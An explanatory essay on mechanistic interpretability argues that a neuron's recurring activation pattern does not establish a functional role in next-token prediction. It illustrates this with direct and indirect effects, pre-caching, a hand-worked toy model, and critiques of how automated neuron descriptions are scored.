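# Why a recurring activation pattern does not show that a neuron has a role in next-token prediction

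## What a neuron is and what it would mean for it to have a role

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. One of its simplest methods is to run a large amount of text through a language model and look at the passages on which a single unit, called a neuron, is most active. These passages often have something obvious in common, such as containing a year or an opening bracket, or being in French. Such a pattern does not show that the model uses the neuron to predict what comes next, though it is easy to conclude that it does. Understanding why requires knowing what a neuron computes and where its output goes.

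Most of what follows uses one example, an imaginary neuron that fires on four-digit years, such as the 1987 in "She left Prague in 1987". Such a neuron is plausible. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) identified neurons in ten open models that are consistently more active on a number labelled as a year than on the same digits labelled as a plain number.

### From text to a prediction

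A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or strings of digits. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It does this at every position, so "She left Prague in 1987" yields one prediction after "Prague", another after "in" and another after "1987". (Some models split 1987 into several tokens, but here it counts as one.)

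Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each position the model keeps a running vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector starts out as a representation of the token itself, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers affect one another only by way of what they add to it and read from it. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) then works on each position separately. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at some position after layer $\ell$, then

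$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

Neurons are the units of the MLP. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use the word only for these units, while Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply it to any single dimension of any component's output. The difference matters when comparing findings, because a dimension of the residual stream, unlike an MLP neuron, has no input or output weights of its own.

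An MLP neuron does its work in a few steps.

- The model first normalises the residual stream, which means rescaling it to a standard size. Call the result $x$.
- The neuron has a vector of input weights, $w_{\text{in}}$, as long as $x$. The model multiplies the two entry by entry and sums the products. The sum is large when $x$ points in roughly the same direction as $w_{\text{in}}$.
- A non-linear function $g$ turns the sum, plus a constant $b$, into the activation, $n = g(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b)$. In the common choices of $g$, large positive sums pass through almost unchanged and clearly negative ones come out at or near zero.
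- The neuron also has a vector of output weights, $w_{\text{out}}$. The model multiplies this vector by $n$ and adds the result to the residual stream.

The output of the whole MLP is the sum of these contributions, $\sum_u n_u w_{\text{out},u}$, apart from a constant in some models. The year neuron's input weights line up with whatever earlier layers leave in the stream at a year. Suppose the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs is 6 at "1987" and −2 at "Prague". The activation is then about 6 at the year and about 0 at the city, so the model adds about six times the output weights at the first position and practically nothing at the second. In the gated MLPs of newer models such as Llama and Gemma, the activation is a product of two terms, each with its own input weight vector. This activation can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output weights from the stream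 (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*).

Models have many neurons (GPT2-medium, tiny by present standards, has 98,304), but people usually study them individually because $g$ acts on each one separately. Ferrando and colleagues point out that this makes individual neurons more likely to mean something on their own than the dimensions of a space that could be rotated without changing the model's behaviour. This is not guaranteed, though, since many neurons fire on several unrelated things.

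A neuron has two separate sets of weights. As Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) explain in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, the input weights determine which inputs activate the neuron, and the output weights determine its downstream effects. The phrase "year neuron" is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to what activates the neuron or to how the neuron affects the output. For example, Gurnee and colleagues show a neuron that makes years less probable as the next token, but this effect doesn't establish whether the neuron activates on years in the input.

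After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get a score called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In a vocabulary of three tokens, for example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. What a neuron adds to the stream can affect the logits directly, through the final normalisation and unembedding, or indirectly, by changing what later layers compute.

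### Responding, encoding and being used

People who call something a year neuron may have any of three claims in mind.

Saying that a neuron responds to years means that its activation tends to be higher on years than on other text. We can settle whether this is true by recording the neuron's activations over a body of text, at least for text of that kind.

**"The neuron encodes years"** means that an observer who sees only the neuron's activation can tell whether the token is a year. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a labelled property of the input from the model's activations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) restricts some of its probes to a single neuron. Such a probe classifies the token as a year when the neuron's activation is above a threshold.

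A neuron can respond strongly to a kind of token without encoding it well, meaning that an observer can't reliably tell from the neuron's activation whether a token is of that kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 tokens in a text of 100,000 are years, and the neuron fires on 95% of the years and 2% of everything else. It responds strongly to years, but it fires on 475 years and 1,990 other tokens (prices, page numbers, postcodes), so an observer who guesses "year" whenever it fires is right 19% of the time. A neuron can also encode years by being active on nearly every other token and silent on years, though nobody scanning its most active passages would notice.

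**The model uses the neuron when years occur** if its next-token prediction there depends on the neuron's activation. For example, a closing bracket is a likely continuation of "(Novak, 1987". To test for use, we can change the neuron's activation at "1987", leave everything earlier alone, and let the model recompute everything after it. If the probability of the bracket changes, the prediction depends on the activation. Use relates the activation to the output, while responding and encoding relate the input to the activation.

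In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) distinguish information that is encoded from information that is used. To show use, modifying the neurons must change the model's prediction, and only with respect to the attribute in question. Their neurons are dimensions of word representations, but the same standard applies to MLP neurons. Sajjad and colleagues apply the same distinction to the field's methods. They say that collecting the text that activates a neuron and training probes on the neuron both identify concepts that neurons have learned, but that neither method inherently reflects how much the neurons matter to the model's performance.

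Philosophers have drawn much the same distinction. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, but no part of the tree uses that information. Fred Dretske distinguished natural information, which is lawful covariation and is found throughout the physical world, from representation, which requires a state that has a function within a system. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) applies this distinction to neural networks, arguing that a system can have high mutual information with a variable (its state greatly reduces one's uncertainty about the variable) without containing any state that has the functional role of representing it. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), what a representation is for depends on the downstream parts that use it as well as on its causes.

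People disagree about how much of this the word "representation" should imply. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a set of criteria by Harding, including that the system must use the information in its activations to perform a given task. It raises the objection that tying the criteria to a task makes the notion of representation less general, so it explains less. That may be right about representation, but it doesn't affect the claim about the year neuron, which is specifically about predicting the next token.

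A neuron has a **functional role** in next-token prediction if it contributes to the prediction in the contexts where the pattern occurs, so that changing its activation there would change the prediction in a specific way.

One is the word "there". If the year neuron also fires occasionally on telephone numbers, and the model's predictions depend on it only in those cases, it has a role, but not the one its pattern suggested.

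The other is "in a specific way". Almost any change to almost any neuron will shift the logits slightly, so mere dependence is close to trivial. A claim of use should specify which tokens become more or less likely. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) contains a good example of such a claim, although it concerns a set of directions inside the network and not a single neuron. If those directions carry the year, then on the prompt "In 1987, there", swapping in the representation of a different year should shift the tense of the verb that the model predicts, for instance from "was" towards "will". The verb doesn't come straight after the year, and attention has carried the information forward to a later position, so a claim of use also has to specify which prediction it is about.

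Researchers use the term "role" loosely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) allows a description of a component's functional role to state what causes it to activate, what happens after it activates, or preferably both. By that usage, "fires on years" is already half a description of a role. This is harmless as long as nobody treats what activates a neuron as evidence of what its activation does. The paper treats every such description as a hypothesis until someone has validated it.

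### The inference in premises

Hardly anyone writes the argument from pattern to role out in full. Written out, it goes something like this:

1. The neuron fires regularly on X (in the example, on years).
2. A regularity in a trained network exists because it helps the network do what it was trained to do.
3. What helps must affect the next-token prediction when X occurs.

Therefore the neuron has a role in predicting the token after X.

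A record of activations can establish only the first premise of this argument, which is the only one about what the neuron fires on. It is still reasonable to suspect that a conspicuous pattern is there for a reason, because training adjusts all of a model's weights to improve its next-token predictions.

We need evidence that this regularity is not a by-product before concluding that it exists because it helps. Sharkey and colleagues note that the most activating examples often suggest a plausible explanation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction in activation space. Even if the regularity helps, it may not affect the prediction at X, so we also need evidence about where the neuron's output goes. Training can produce features that are irrelevant to the present prediction and useful only at later positions, which *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine,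 2024) calls pre-caching.

The first premise establishes little by itself. If we took a year neuron that does have a role and replaced its output weights with zeros, its activations on any given text would stay exactly the same, because its output only reaches later parts of the network. It would fire on 1987 as strongly as before, and a probe would read years from it as accurately, but it would contribute nothing to any prediction. Nobody expects training to leave a neuron in quite that condition, but we can't check that expectation from the activations, which would be the same whether it was right or wrong.

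## How a neuron's activation reaches the next-token prediction

A neuron's output weights and every layer above it come between its activation and the next-token prediction. Following a change in one activation up through the network helps show how much about the neuron's role cannot be determined from a record of its activations.

### The effect of one neuron

If we change the year neuron's activation at "1987" from 6 to 0 and keep all earlier computation the same, the residual stream at that position, just after the neuron's layer, changes by exactly −6 times the neuron's output weights. In general, a change of $\Delta n$ in the activation changes the stream by $\Delta n\, w_{\text{out}}$. The later layers then receive a different vector and their outputs change too, so there is no simple exact formula for the change in the logits.

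For small changes there is a good approximation, because a smooth function looks like a straight line close up. The Jacobian of the logits, $J$, is a table of slopes, with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each dimension of the stream. Each entry is the rate at which one logit changes as one number in the stream changes. If $\Delta z$ is the change in the logits, then to first order (leaving out everything that shrinks faster than the change itself)

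$$\Delta z \approx \Delta n \, J\, w_{\text{out}} .$$

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the same relationship to find directions in the stream that make particular words more likely. There is a separate $J$ for the neuron's own position and for each later position, because a change in the stream at one position can alter the final stream at that position and all later ones.

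After the softmax, the probability of token $i$ changes, to first order, by

$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i \Big(\Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j \,\Delta z_j\Big),$$

so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average logit, where likelier tokens count for more in the average. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measures how much a direction in the stream matters by the standard deviation of the logit changes, weighted in the same way. That measure is zero when every logit moves by the same amount.

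The activation record gives us $n$. It doesn't fix $w_{\text{out}}$, which we could set to zero, as with the year neuron earlier, and get the same record. Nor does it fix $J$, which depends on the weights of all the later layers, and we could replace those layers entirely without changing the record either. Attention can carry a neuron's output to later positions, but only in layers above the neuron's own, so the output never comes back to affect the neuron's activation further along in the same text. (It can when the model is writing the text itself, because a different prediction may lead to a different next token.)

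$J$ also depends on the passage, so the same activation can have different effects in different places. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, give the example of a text that introduces the rule "today is opposite day", after which a model has to process the same features differently. They also warn that an average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them. A neuron's average effect over a large body of text may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on any given year.

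A neuron can fire very strongly without affecting the output. In the same paper, Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected for its large average effect downstream can account for arbitrarily little, or arbitrarily much, of the variation in a model's activations. For example, if activations have two dimensions and later layers use only the first, we can make activity along the second as large as we like without changing the output. *Output-Aware Block Influence* (2026) makes a similar point about deleting whole layers. Its estimate of the damage weights what a layer writes by how strongly the rest of the network transmits it, so anything written in a direction that the network doesn't transmit adds nothing to the estimate. Without that weighting, the estimate reduces to the size of what the layer writes.

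The formula is accurate only where the straight-line approximation holds. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, note that this range is smaller where the function curves more. In the model Qwen3-8B, they found that linear maps of this kind were more accurate for layers closer to the output. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), which perturbs a model's weights, the first-order term accounted for 89.7% of the cases in which a perturbation changed the model's top-ranked token. Switching off a strongly active neuron may be a bigger change than those perturbations, so for a particular neuron it is safer to make the change and rerun the model.

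### Direct, indirect and total effects

The formula splits into a direct and an indirect part. Take a model with one more layer after the neuron, and let $F(h)$ be what that layer adds to the stream $h$. The final stream is $h + F(h)$. A small change $\delta$ in $h$ changes it by $\delta + F'\delta$, where $F'$ is the Jacobian of $F$. Write $W_U$ for the unembedding and $N$ for the Jacobian of the final normalisation, and put in the neuron's contribution for $\delta$:

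$$\Delta z \approx \underbrace{\Delta n\, W_U N\, w_{\text{out}}}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Delta n\, W_U N F'\, w_{\text{out}}}_{\text{indirect}} .$$

The direct effect passes through no later attention or MLP layer. The indirect effect passes through at least one, and the two together make up the total effect. With more layers, the indirect effect becomes a sum over every such route. A neuron in the first layer of a twelve-layer model has 22 attention and MLP parts above it, which gives one direct route and $2^{22}-1$, or about four million, indirect ones. Elhage and colleagues expand small attention-only models into end-to-end paths in this way and study the paths separately.

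The direct effect is fairly easy to calculate. For any one token, it is the neuron's activation times the product of that token's unembedding row and the neuron's output weights, after the final normalisation has rescaled those weights. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) derives the same expression for attention outputs, approximating the final normalisation, $N$, as a simple rescaling.

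An indirect route may run through a single later neuron. Elhage and colleagues call the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights "virtual weights", because it describes how strongly the earlier layer's output feeds into the later layer. Suppose this product is 0.5 for the year neuron and some later neuron, ignoring normalisation. An activation of 6 then adds 3 to the later neuron's weighted sum. If the rest of that sum is −2, the later neuron's activation rises from near 0 to about 1, and it adds its own output to the stream. If the rest is −10, the later neuron's activation stays near 0 with or without the year neuron's input, and this route carries nothing. The year neuron's activation is 6 in both cases, but its effect through this route depends on the later neuron's other inputs.

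Later layers can also delete what a neuron has written to the stream, which otherwise stays there. Elhage and colleagues suggest that some MLP neurons do this by reading a direction and writing its negative. If a later neuron completely erased the year neuron's output before anything else read it, the direct effect could be large, but the indirect effect would be equal and opposite, so the total effect would be zero.

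To test whether a model uses an activation, researchers change it and recompute everything after it, which measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, they hold the later layers' outputs at their original values. Researchers differ on whether the direct effect includes changes in the final normalisation's scale. That scale depends on the whole stream, so it changes slightly whenever any neuron's activation does. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, hold the scale fixed as well, which makes the direct effect exactly linear. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, do the same, and count effects through the scale only as part of the total effect.

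McGrath and colleagues measured the direct and total effects of every attention and MLP layer in a 7-billion-parameter model, on prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. To measure the total effect, they replaced a layer's output with its output on other prompts and recorded the change in the logit of the model's top token. The two effects were only weakly correlated except in late layers. The direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers, because later layers partly made up for the loss. Without this compensation, we might expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since later layers lose an input too. These results are for whole layers, and single neurons may behave differently, but the direct effect clearly can't be used as a substitute for the total effect.

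A component can also matter a good deal while having little direct effect. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) splits the logit of a model's answer exactly into each component's direct contribution. Attention in layers 30–35 contributed +0.66 and attention in layers 21–29 only +0.14, although the late attention was reading and copying information that earlier steps had collected. This method credits the last component to write the information and omits the component it came from. An ordinary derivative mixes the direct and indirect paths. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) separates them by controlling which paths the gradient calculation may follow, then multiplies the resulting sensitivity by the strength of the source's activation, so activation strength is only one of two factors in the result.

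### Effects on later tokens

The year neuron's output at "1987" may change predictions many tokens later, but only indirectly, through attention in later layers. A neuron in the last layer can affect only the prediction at its own position, because no later attention can carry its output to other positions. A neuron in an earlier layer may affect the prediction of the next token, later tokens, or both. If it affects only later tokens, it has a role in the model but not in predicting the token right after the year.

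Yan and colleagues measured how strongly a change at one position reaches the final stream at the same position and at later ones. A small share of position pairs carried most of the influence. In the later layers, each position's influence on itself was especially strong. Elsewhere, a few positions influenced many later ones. So the earlier a neuron's layer, the less safe it is to assume that its effect falls on the next token.

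Training encourages models to prepare for later tokens. The training loss adds up the errors at all positions, so the weights are adjusted partly according to how a computation at one position affects later predictions. Wu and colleagues measured the contribution of this part of the adjustment by training "myopic" models without it. They compared two explanations of why earlier computations help later predictions. Under pre-caching, the model computes features at one position specifically for use at later ones. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best serve the present prediction also happen to help later ones.

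The first experiment used an artificial task that nearly requires pre-caching. The input at each position is a random number $x_n$ and a flag. With probability $p$, the correct output is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten inputs. Otherwise it is $x_n$. The value $\sin(10x_n)$ is therefore never part of the correct output at position $n$. A two-layer transformer with ordinary training computed it there anyway, and a linear probe could read it from the residual stream after the first layer. This was true even with $p$ at 0.01, when about 90% of these values are not used in any later output either ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$). With $p$ at 0.3, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03. Always answering zero would give a loss of 1.26.

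The value remained in the stream at position $n$ to the end, but the final matrix did not use it. A recording of a unit that tracked $\sin(10x_n)$ would show a perfect regularity at every position, but the unit would have no role in the output at the position where it was active.

On ordinary text the effect was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all reached 5.33, so about 94% of the benefit of earlier positions remained without pre-caching. Wu and colleagues take this as support for breadcrumbs, at least in small models. Pre-caching mattered more as model size increased within the Pythia family, up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is still small by present standards.

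Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps prediction at some positions will also appear at others where it doesn't help. The year neuron might matter after "(Novak, 1987" and fire just as strongly on the date in a page footer, where neither the next prediction nor any later one depends on it.

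Rofin and colleagues traced all three sources of training signal in a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some squares do not affect which moves are legal next. The training signal from the next move did not measurably push the model to represent those squares (the 95% interval ran from −4.69 to 2.74 on their scale). The signals from later moves and from shared weights did, with intervals of 0.55 to 3.05 and 2.93 to 9.91. Probes could read these squares from the model better than chance, though less well than squares that affected the next move. This is a counterexample to the third premise of the argument from pattern to role, that whatever helps must help where the pattern occurs.

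For a finished language model, Rofin and colleagues propose a ratio that anyone can compute without retraining. Remove a feature at position $i$ and compare the model's predictions before and after, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another that is zero when they are the same. If $d_{i+1}$ is the divergence for the token straight after position $i$, and $d_j$ the divergence for a token further along, then

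$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}} .$$

A high $Q$ means that the feature's influence falls mostly on later tokens. They applied this measure to Gemma 2 2B, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the residual stream down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Features that fire on code and other formal text had more extreme values of $Q$, both high and low, than other features. The numerator adds up many predictions and the denominator covers only one, so a ratio well above 1 doesn't mean that the next token is unaffected. Only a $d_{i+1}$ near zero would show that. These features are directions in the residual stream, as were the units that Wu and colleagues examined, so neither paper counts the MLP neurons that affect only later tokens.

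Such neurons can't be identified just by checking whether their activations predict later tokens, because an activation can predict a token without the model using it to produce that token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that if a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many future tokens, though the task requires no planning. Rofin and colleagues found that the features most useful for predicting upcoming tokens from the stream tended, if anything, to have a lower $Q$. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls for evidence that a model uses information as well as evidence that it encodes it. For a neuron, the test is to change its activation at the year and look at the predictions at each later position. The text in between has to stay fixed, or a change in the first prediction would alter the input to all the others.

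### One activation pattern with several effects

A model small enough to work out by hand shows that a neuron's activations alone do not determine its effect on the prediction. The model's residual stream has four dimensions, and its vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in the unembedding are A = (1, 0, 0, 1), B = (0, 1, 0, 1) and C = (0, 0, 0, 1). No layers follow the neuron, so it affects the logits only directly, and for now there is no normalisation. Each token's logit is the dot product of the residual stream and the token's row.

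Without the neuron, the stream is (1, 1, 0, 0), the logits are 1, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The neuron fires with activation 2 whenever some pattern X occurs and is inactive otherwise. Its input weights, and therefore its activations, are the same in every case below. The cases differ only in its output weights and, in the last two rows, the presence of a second neuron that also fires with activation 2 on X.

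| Output weights | Stream on X | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron absent | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 2, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 2) | 3, 3, 2 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0), with a second neuron writing (−1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
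| The same pair after removing the first neuron | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | −1, 1, 0 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 |

With output weights (1, 0, 0, 0), the neuron doubles the probability of A, which is the kind of effect people usually mean when they say a neuron has a role.

With (0, 0, 1, 0), the neuron writes to a dimension where every token's row has a zero, so the logits don't change. Exact zeros are rare in a real model, and as *Rethinking Neural Thickets* notes, any change outside the directions that the rest of the network maps to zero will shift the logits to first order. But the effect may be tiny, or it may appear at a later position. If the model had another attention layer that copied the third dimension at X into the first dimension at the next position, and the stream there was otherwise (1, 1, 0, 0), the neuron would raise A to 0.84 one token later without affecting the prediction of the token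 right after X.

The output weights (0, 0, 0, 1) raise every logit by 2. This has no effect on the probabilities, because adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by the same number:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_i}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

An increase in a token's logit is therefore not evidence that the token has become more likely. McGrath and colleagues subtract the average logit before they measure anything, which removes any constant added to all the logits.

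In the last two rows, the pair of neurons contributes nothing because their outputs cancel. Removing only the first neuron leaves nothing to cancel the second one's output, and A falls from 0.42 to 0.09. The first neuron therefore has a functional role by definition, since changing its activation on X changes the prediction in a specific way. Yet removing both neurons would leave the model's predictions on X unchanged. The effect of removing the first neuron alone depends on the second responding to X independently. If the second were in a later layer and fired only because of the first neuron's output, removing the first would also stop the second from firing, and the prediction wouldn't change. Finding out how often neurons in real models duplicate or offset one another requires experiments on groups of neurons.

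With RMS normalisation added, in its plain form without learned scales, the model divides the stream by the square root of the average of its squared entries. For (1, 1, 0, 0) the divisor is about 0.71, so the first two entries become 1.41 and the probabilities are about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.11. When the neuron writes to the unread third dimension, the stream is (1, 1, 2, 0) and the divisor is 1.22, so the first two entries become only 0.82. A and B fall to about 0.41 each, and C rises to 0.18. The neuron still favours neither A nor B, but it makes the distribution flatter and the model less confident. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that work in much this way, known as entropy neurons, in the last layers of real models. The neuron that raises all logits equally now has the same flattening effect, because it enlarges the stream by the same amount.

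This case also shows how the first-order formula can fail. When the neuron is silent, the slope of the divisor in the third dimension is exactly zero, so the formula predicts that the neuron has no effect. Using the slopes at the point where the neuron is firing, the formula predicts that switching it off will raise the logit of A from 0.82 to 1.36, while the true value is 1.41.

In all of these models, except where we removed the neuron, a researcher who looked only at activations would see a 2 on each occurrence of X and a 0 everywhere else. A neuron with this pattern could promote a token, have its output cancelled by another neuron, have no effect, or change the model's confidence without favouring any particular token.

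## What records of activations show

A record of activations is a table with a row for every token in a body of text and a column for every neuron. To make one, researchers run the text through the model and save the activations. This takes little enough compute that Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, did it for a model with 66 billion parameters on a single GPU, loading one layer at a time. It is harder to get from a column of numbers to a statement such as "this neuron fires on years".

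### From numbers to a description

The usual method is to sort a neuron's column and read the passages with the highest activations, known as its top-activating examples. These are a tiny part of what the neuron responds to. The invented neuron from earlier fired on 475 years and 1,990 other tokens in a text of 100,000 tokens, so its top 20 examples are less than 1% of its firings. If years produce its largest activations, all 20 examples will be years, even though four out of five firings are on something else.

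Statistics over the full range of a neuron's activations give a better picture than its top examples alone. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons' activations by the concept present in the text. Even the neurons that stood out most for one concept also responded to others, and the activations for each concept tended to form their own bell-shaped cluster. These clusters overlapped little in the neurons that ranked highest for a concept, and overlapped most in those that ranked lowest. Such a neuron might average 6 on years and 3 on prices, and someone who read only its top examples would miss its response to prices.

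Large models have too many neurons for people to read examples for each one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarises the procedure:

1. GPT-4 reads five 64-token passages on which the neuron is most active and writes a short description, such as "four-digit years".
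2. GPT-4 then sees only the description and some passages, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token. This step is called simulation.
3. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

Only about 1,000 of the neurons, or 0.33%, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. The scores were based on either five random passages or a mixture of five random and five top-activating passages. The mixture gives steadier scores, but it favours descriptions that fit the neuron's strongest activations. In its post announcing the work, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's, though they improved when GPT-4 had to come up with possible counterexamples and revise its descriptions.

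*NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several language-model agents on each neuron, still scores its descriptions by the same correlation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) extended automatic description to the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find, and introduced two scores that take less compute. In detection, a model uses the description to predict which passages contain tokens that activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description.

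However, a high score may have little to do with the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, compared GPT-4's published predictions for 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons with a rule that does not use the description. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top-activating passages first, so the rule predicts activity throughout the first five passages and none in the rest. The rule's correlation with the true activations was 0.227, and GPT-4's was 0.160. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, which favours it, but such rules do well for a general reason. If $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in activations that comes from differences between the passages' averages, a prediction that is constant within each passage can reach a correlation of $\eta$ without identifying any token that activates the neuron. For these neurons, $\eta$ was 0.288.

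Fuzzing has a similar weakness. The website Neuronpedia stores fuzzing tests in which each positive passage is 17 tokens long and usually has the feature's strongest activation in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, and the rule scored 0.880 under a less favourable assumption about where they were. The descriptions do contain some information. When Chen cut passages at random points, which removes the positional clue, the correlation between one commercial model's predictions and the activations was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

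A simulation score measures only how well a description predicts activations, so even a perfect score would not show what the neuron's output does. Bills and colleagues also tried ablation scoring, which takes more compute. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how closely the model's behaviour matches the original. This takes the neuron's effects into account, but only to grade a description of when it fires. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues found that even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal efficacy.

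Some newer systems describe what activates a neuron separately from how it affects the output. *ADAG* (2026), for example, gives each cluster of neurons one description of the input tokens that activate it and another of the output tokens that it promotes or suppresses. It tests an output description by having a model use it to predict, on a scale from −10 to 10, how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses each of several possible continuations.

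### Patterns that depend on the text

A clear pattern in a neuron's top examples may reflect the text more than the neuron. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in BERT, an early transformer. A neuron's activations could seem to encode a single, simple concept when they actually encoded something far more complex.

Suppose a neuron's top examples in Wikipedia are all years, while in novels they are mostly ages and house numbers. Someone who used only Wikipedia could easily conclude that the neuron encodes years.

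Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the data and partly to the geometry of the space in which BERT represents text. Common text collections cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences, so the most activating sentences in one collection may be quite unlike those in another. If similar sentences lie close together in BERT's space, the sentences furthest along any direction will tend to resemble one another.

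BERT learns to fill in missing words rather than to predict the next one, so these findings may not carry over exactly to the MLP neurons of a next-token predictor. But a narrow dataset can mislead us about any kind of unit.

Scores for descriptions also depend on which activating examples are sampled. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly described and scored SAE features in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. When they only reworded the descriptions, the estimates for simulation scores were 0.86 and 0.93. When they drew a new random set of activating examples from the same body of text, the estimates fell to −0.02 and −0.05, so a feature's score on one draw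 did not predict its score on the next.

The average over all features hides this, because it changes much less. Researchers who pick the best-described features for closer study will be more affected. The ten highest-scoring features on the Pile and the ten on C4, both collections of general text, overlapped less than they would by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that specialisation is unlikely to explain this, because the two collections are so similar, though it could explain why a feature scores well on Wikipedia and badly on computer code.

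A correlation can also be real while the obvious interpretation of it is wrong. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) studied when a model could do without the non-linear part of an MLP layer. For each token position, he measured how much the model's loss rose when a linear approximation replaced the layer. He also trained a gate to predict from the layer's input whether the replacement would be harmless. The gate was not part of the model, but it had a vector of input weights and worked much like a neuron.

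In GPT-2 Medium, the gate's direction correlated with whether the token was a function word, such as "the" or "of". The strength of the correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.62 across layers. This suggested that function words and content words need different amounts of non-linear processing. But when Balogh compared function-word status with the measured rise in loss, the correlation was only 0.002 in layer 1 and 0.05 in layer 23. He concluded that function words tend to occur in particular contexts, and that the gate was responding to those contexts.

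Balogh tested the idea behind the function-word correlation, that the need for non-linear processing depends on the token, but he didn't recompute the correlation itself on other text. In one set of Wikipedia articles, he identified 221 tokens whose average rise in loss was above 0.05. He found 149 of them in other Wikipedia articles, where only 47 were still above 0.05 and 40 had an average below zero. The correlation between the tokens' averages in the two sets was 0.041. With a collection of fiction, it was −0.062.

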